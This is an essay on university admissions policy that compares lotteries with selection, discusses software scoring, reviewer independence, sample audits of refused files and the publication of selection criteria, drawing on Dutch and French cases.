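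The students whom the school had rejected did not perform significantly differently from those it had selected. But only 57 of them had been rejected on the tests, so the study could easily have missed a real difference for that group. They were 13 percentage points less likely to finish in three years, though the gap had almost closed by the fourth year. People who had entered only the lottery took longer to finish, even after adjustment for school grades. Vos and colleagues suggest that students at risk of delay avoid a demanding procedure if they can. A lottery can still require some effort from applicants. Radboud University, for example, makes them read about the programme and the profession before they enter the draw.

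At Utrecht, biomedical students admitted by selection were more likely than those admitted by lottery to pass their first year and to graduate within four years. Meeuwsen and colleagues found that characteristics such as school grades, age and gender explained the difference. Selection can still be useful, since selecting on grades is one way to admit students with good grades. Selection also brought in fewer men, mostly because fewer applied.

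The main objection to a lottery is that it ignores merit. *Rationales for a Lottery Among the Qualified to Select Medical Trainees*, an editorial on the Dutch experience, argues that random choice is the only option left when nobody can make a valid choice among roughly equal candidates. This is convincing for A and B, but it doesn't justify a draw between applicants with 16 and 10, because grades do predict results. Research that the University of Groningen reviewed found that medical students admitted on their grades did best and those admitted by lottery alone did worst, although the groups did not differ later in clinical placements or graduation. The university expects lotteries to lower success rates and raise its costs, but it made them the default for the sake of equal opportunity.

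The University of Groningen's psychology programme kept selection, using tests based on its own coursework. These tests predict later results well. Researchers in Rotterdam likewise found that a trial of studying was the only part of selection there that predicted first-year success, but it disadvantaged applicants with a migration background or a foreign diploma. UKrant's *Three UG courses will switch to an unweighted draw* reports that international business kept selection because it feared that good students would go to universities where their grades gave them a better chance.

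A pure lottery leaves no room for human judgement of applicants. Groningen expects a notary to draw lots for all its programmes in half a day. This is more honest than a two-hour meeting that approves a spreadsheet, because nobody claims to have assessed the applicants who lose, but they are still rejected without anyone having considered them.

A board can combine judgement with chance by reading the files before holding a lottery. Suppose the triage board reads its 1,000 files for the remaining 250 places. It finds 100 applicants who are clearly the strongest, 500 who are clearly weaker and 400 it can't separate. The 100 get places, and the 400 draw lots for the other 150, with a 37.5 percent chance each. Readers no longer have to decide who is 250th and who is 251st. The lines between the groups are still arbitrary, as Groningen objects, but an applicant who narrowly misses the top group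 keeps some chance of a place.

### Independent readings

A lottery won't help if readers used the software's scores to sort applicants into groups. Readers can avoid this by recording their own scores before they see the software's. Doing so also catches more disagreements under a rule like Virginia Tech's, which sends a file to a second person when the two scores differ by more than two points. In the earlier anchoring example, the software gave 11 and a reader who would have given 15 settled on 13. That two-point difference is too small to trigger a second review, but the original four-point difference would have triggered one.

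The board should also shuffle the files, or their order will give the ranking away.

Software saves less time when reviewers judge applications independently. In Texas, GRADE saved the most time only once reviewers could see its scores, which they often just confirmed. A university that counts on similar savings is therefore planning for less independent judgement.

The evidence for hiding scores comes mainly from studies outside admissions, such as Swaroop and colleagues' experiments with puzzles about sick aliens. In the American field experiment, the choice of score had little detectable effect. An admissions office like that one might gain little from hiding the score, but it would also lose little, because its officers read the files anyway.

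Full readings are most useful near the cut-off, and the size of the tool's errors suggests how far from it to read. If the standard error is half a point, an applicant one point below the cut-off belongs above it only if their score is too low by at least two standard errors, which happens about 2 percent of the time. With 60 applicants in every tenth of a point, reading everyone within a point on either side means reading 1,200 files, which takes 200 hours. Halving the tool's error would halve the reading. This assumes that the errors are random. An illness that the formula can't take into account might lower a borderline applicant's score by three points, putting their file far below the range that anyone reads.

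### Auditing the refused files

Reading a random sample of the refused files is the only practical way to estimate how many of those applicants deserved a place. In the triage example, if 1 percent of the 8,750 people refused unread deserved a place, a sample of 300 would have about a 5 percent chance of including none of them. A board that reads 300 files and finds nobody who deserved a place can therefore be 95 percent confident only that the share is below about 1 percent, or 88 people. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of files read.

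| Refused files read, with none deserving a place | Hours | Upper limit on the share (%) | People among the 8,750 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17 | 3 | 263 |
| 300 | 50 | 1 | 88 |
| 1,000 | 167 | 0.3 | 26 |
| 1,500 | 250 | 0.2 | 18 |

Reducing the limit to 18 people takes more time than the board spends on the files around its cut-off. But a university that reads 300 files a year can combine five years of results, or 1,500 files, if neither the tool nor the mix of applicants has changed much. It could also sample more heavily where mistakes are likely, for example among applicants with missing marks or adults returning to study, if it corrects for the uneven sampling when it estimates the total.

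Readers make mistakes too. If they wrongly favour 2 percent of undeserving applicants, they will pick about six of the 300 by mistake, more than the three who would deserve it at a true rate of 1 percent. The board should therefore have a second person read every file that the first reader favours. Rereading these nine files takes an hour and a half.

The board should finish the audit before it submits its list, so that it can still admit any deserving applicants it finds. If it finds three, there are probably dozens more in the unread files, and admitting the three doesn't help the others. The board would do better to read further below the cut-off or change the formula. An audit also can't turn the remaining 8,450 refusals into human decisions, and the British regulator makes the same point about spot checks in its draft guidance.

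### What universities could publish

Outsiders can't tell whether a board did any of this unless it publishes something. Courbon and Gumbs propose that programmes publish the algorithms behind their pre-rankings and state at which stage each criterion counts. They also want each programme's page to list any automatic cut-off next to the criteria. Finally, they propose a shared library of local algorithms for other programmes to reuse. Most of this would take no time away from reading applications, because the information is already in the spreadsheet.

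Applicant B could use the weights to recompute the 14.2. The pupil in the deputies' example could have learned from the stages whether motivation counted before or after the first refusals. A cut-off shows which applicants' files nobody planned to read, and an override rate gives some idea of what the board did with the rest.

Grosperrin, a French senator, notes that Germany, Finland, Sweden, Denmark and Norway generally publish the weights their programmes use. In the Netherlands, the education minister announced that programmes would be legally required to publish the reasoning behind their selection. The medical schools that still select declined to explain their reasoning to Erasmus Magazine in 2026. An adviser at the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights suggests that programmes compare their intake with what a blind lottery would have produced. Outsiders could also make this comparison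 using only the totals.

French governments have defended secrecy as a way to protect teachers' deliberations. In May 2018 the justice minister, Nicole Belloubet, told the National Assembly that disclosure would expose the entire discussions of 13,000 boards, according to Le Monde's *Parcoursup* (2018). She said boards would then either apply their tools mechanically or give them up and process every file by hand. Sophie Joissains, who had led the Senate's opposition, replied that the real secret was that no genuine human sorting took place, because the number of files made it impossible.

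Belloubet's first claim is mistaken about weights and cut-offs. A list of coefficients doesn't reveal what anyone said about an applicant, and a count of overrides need not either, unless the programme is so small that people could guess who moved. The fear of mechanical use is more serious. Grosperrin supports publishing subject coefficients but thinks that publishing every element of the scoring could lead boards to rely more on numbers and less on human appraisal, and make the criteria harder to adjust from year to year. French sports science gives this worry some support, because its formula is published and its boards have almost no discretion over the ranking. However, the boards gave up that discretion by adopting a common formula, and a programme can publish its own formula without adopting a common one.

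Some boards fear lawsuits. Moisan warned that even well-meant practices, such as favouring girls in certain subjects, could carry a legal risk. The Dutch education inspectorate ruled in 2024 that a programme could not prefer women, so the risk is real. But keeping an unlawful criterion secret mainly prevents the people it harms from finding out.

Publishing criteria also helps applicants to game them, though applicants already try. One in ten of more than 3,000 Dutch medical students surveyed had taken a course to improve their chances of selection, and over forty had deliberately repeated a school year for better grades, according to Erasmus Magazine's *House of Representatives supports return of lottery system*. One admitted student told the magazine that it had helped a lot to know a medical student who could say what to put in a CV and a motivation letter. Keeping criteria secret gives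 an advantage to applicants with such contacts.

Publishing some criteria adds more to the problem than publishing others. A pupil who learns that mathematics counts for 60 percent can mostly respond by working harder at mathematics or applying elsewhere, but one who has the exact prompt a language model uses to score essays can have a chatbot rewrite the essay until it scores well. A university could publish what the essay is for, how much it counts and at what stage, and give the prompt only to an independent auditor.
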